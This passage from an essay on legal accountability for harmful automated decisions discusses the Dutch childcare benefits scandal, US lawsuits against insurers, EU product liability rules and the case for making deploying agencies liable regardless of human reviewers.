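The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It also demanded back a full year's benefit over small mistakes. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the selected applications but did not learn why the model had given them a high score.

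The officials were humans in the loop, but many of the worst decisions followed from an all-or-nothing rule that they applied as written. Parliament did more than the courts to force the correction. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the rule until October 2019. Pressure from the parents' lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament led to a parliamentary inquiry, which concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and found failings in the government, parliament and the courts.

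The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. That month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and no official went to prison. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing, but one part of the state was paying another.

Parents receive at least €30,000 each. Answers to questions from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, show that about 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 after a full assessment, and the others received more. The average was about €40,400. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than €1.7 billion under the two main parts of the scheme. A high minimum helps parents who cannot document their losses, although some may receive more than they lost.

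Proving additional losses takes much longer. In February, the Dutch Ministry of Finance acknowledged in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the last full assessments were complete but that some parents had long been waiting for a decision on further damage. The government aims to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027, eight years after the Council of State changed its interpretation.

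### What a claimant must prove in court

In both countries, many victims received money because the government eventually set up a scheme for everyone affected. Someone who sues alone faces more obstacles. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, identifies three in the United States: missing documentation, standing to sue and expert evidence.

Standing is the right to bring a case. To have it in an American federal court, a person usually needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who was refused a benefit can point to the missing payment, but a job applicant may not know that software ranked her. Three patients who sued Cigna lost most of their case because the software they challenged had not processed their insurance claims.

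A claimant needs documents to show why the system failed, but the defendant usually holds them. European data law can help claimants get access. Metcalf and colleagues describe how ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands won access to data and to information about how Uber and its competitor Ola used it. Even with the documents, a claimant may need an expert to analyse the model, and that can cost more than one person's benefits are worth.

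Some discrimination claims also require proof of intent. Black video makers sued YouTube after it restricted their content, but the court rejected their discrimination claim for lack of evidence that YouTube had acted intentionally. A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so this requirement can leave harm without a remedy.

Other laws give the victim no claim for damages. People can complain to an authority about breaches of the EU's AI Act, but they cannot claim compensation under it. California's SB 947 gives dismissed workers no claim of their own for lost wages. Uber's drivers receive nothing from the company's €825 million fine. The GDPR does give people a right to compensation, but they have to prove that a breach caused them damage.

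A contract can offer another way to hold a company responsible. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of deceased patients accuse the insurer of using the nH Predict program to end payment for nursing care too early. UnitedHealth says that the program guides care and that its medical directors decide what to cover. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith, because the insurer's documents had promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The court dismissed the other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them.

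The court also excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process, which an elderly patient may not live to finish. It did not rule on whether the program or the doctors had made the decisions. The parties then disputed which internal documents UnitedHealth had to disclose. As in the Cigna case, the families based their claim on the promise of human judgment and brought it against the insurer rather than the doctors who signed.

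### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can sue the developer without proving that anyone was careless, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

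A human approval does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. If a defective model and a careless reviewer together cause an injury, the victim can recover full damages from the developer. This rule directly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failures.

But the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. If the warehouse worker developed depression because a defective model stopped her income, she might have a claim for that illness. She could not recover the unpaid benefit, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Most wrongful refusals of benefits, loans and jobs therefore fall outside it.

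The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

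The proposal might not have helped the warehouse worker even if legislators had adopted it. Its preamble excluded cases where AI only advised the person who made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the victim could trace such damage to the human's act, as in any other case. But this exclusion would have left claimants with the least help where the official approved a score he could not understand. It would also have given agencies another reason to add a reviewer, who, as Green warned, can shield the people behind a faulty system from blame.

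### Making the deployer pay whatever the reviewer did

A legislature can avoid that result by making the deployer liable for a wrongful decision regardless of who approved it. The agency chose the model, employs the reviewer and can spread the cost over a million claims. It could still discipline a dishonest official or recover money from the developer, but the claimant would not have to work out which of them was at fault.

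In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU applied part of this principle to data protection. A lawyer kept receiving advertising after he objected to it, and the company blamed someone who had not followed instructions. The Court held that an organisation cannot escape liability merely by showing that a person acting under its authority made the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues also place the duty to design effective oversight on the company, whether or not the human causes the harm.

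Liability changes the agency's incentives only if enough people receive compensation. Suppose the agency owes €500 for each wrongful refusal, on top of the arrears. Reviewing every refusal prevents 12,000 wrongful refusals and costs €1 million (25,000 hours at €40 an hour). If the agency had to find and compensate everyone it wrongly refused, the review would save it €6 million in compensation. If it had to compensate only the 960 people who won an appeal, it would pay €480,000 in total, less than half the cost of the review. A duty to reopen similar cases would therefore strengthen deployer liability as well as help people who never complained.

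Taxpayers would bear the cost when the deployer is a public body. Managers who approved a faulty system could keep their jobs, and some of those responsible for Robodebt had time to leave theirs. This is a good reason to hold senior people personally responsible when they conceal a known fault, in addition to compensating its victims. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, finds that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

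Even if the agency were liable regardless of what its officials decided, they would still have work to do. They could phone the warehouse worker, read her letter and make an exception for hardship. Their reports of recurring errors would also show what the agency knew. Suppose three officials report in March that the form has no space for back pay, and in June the agency refuses another claimant for the same reason. She could use those reports to prove that its managers already knew about the problem.
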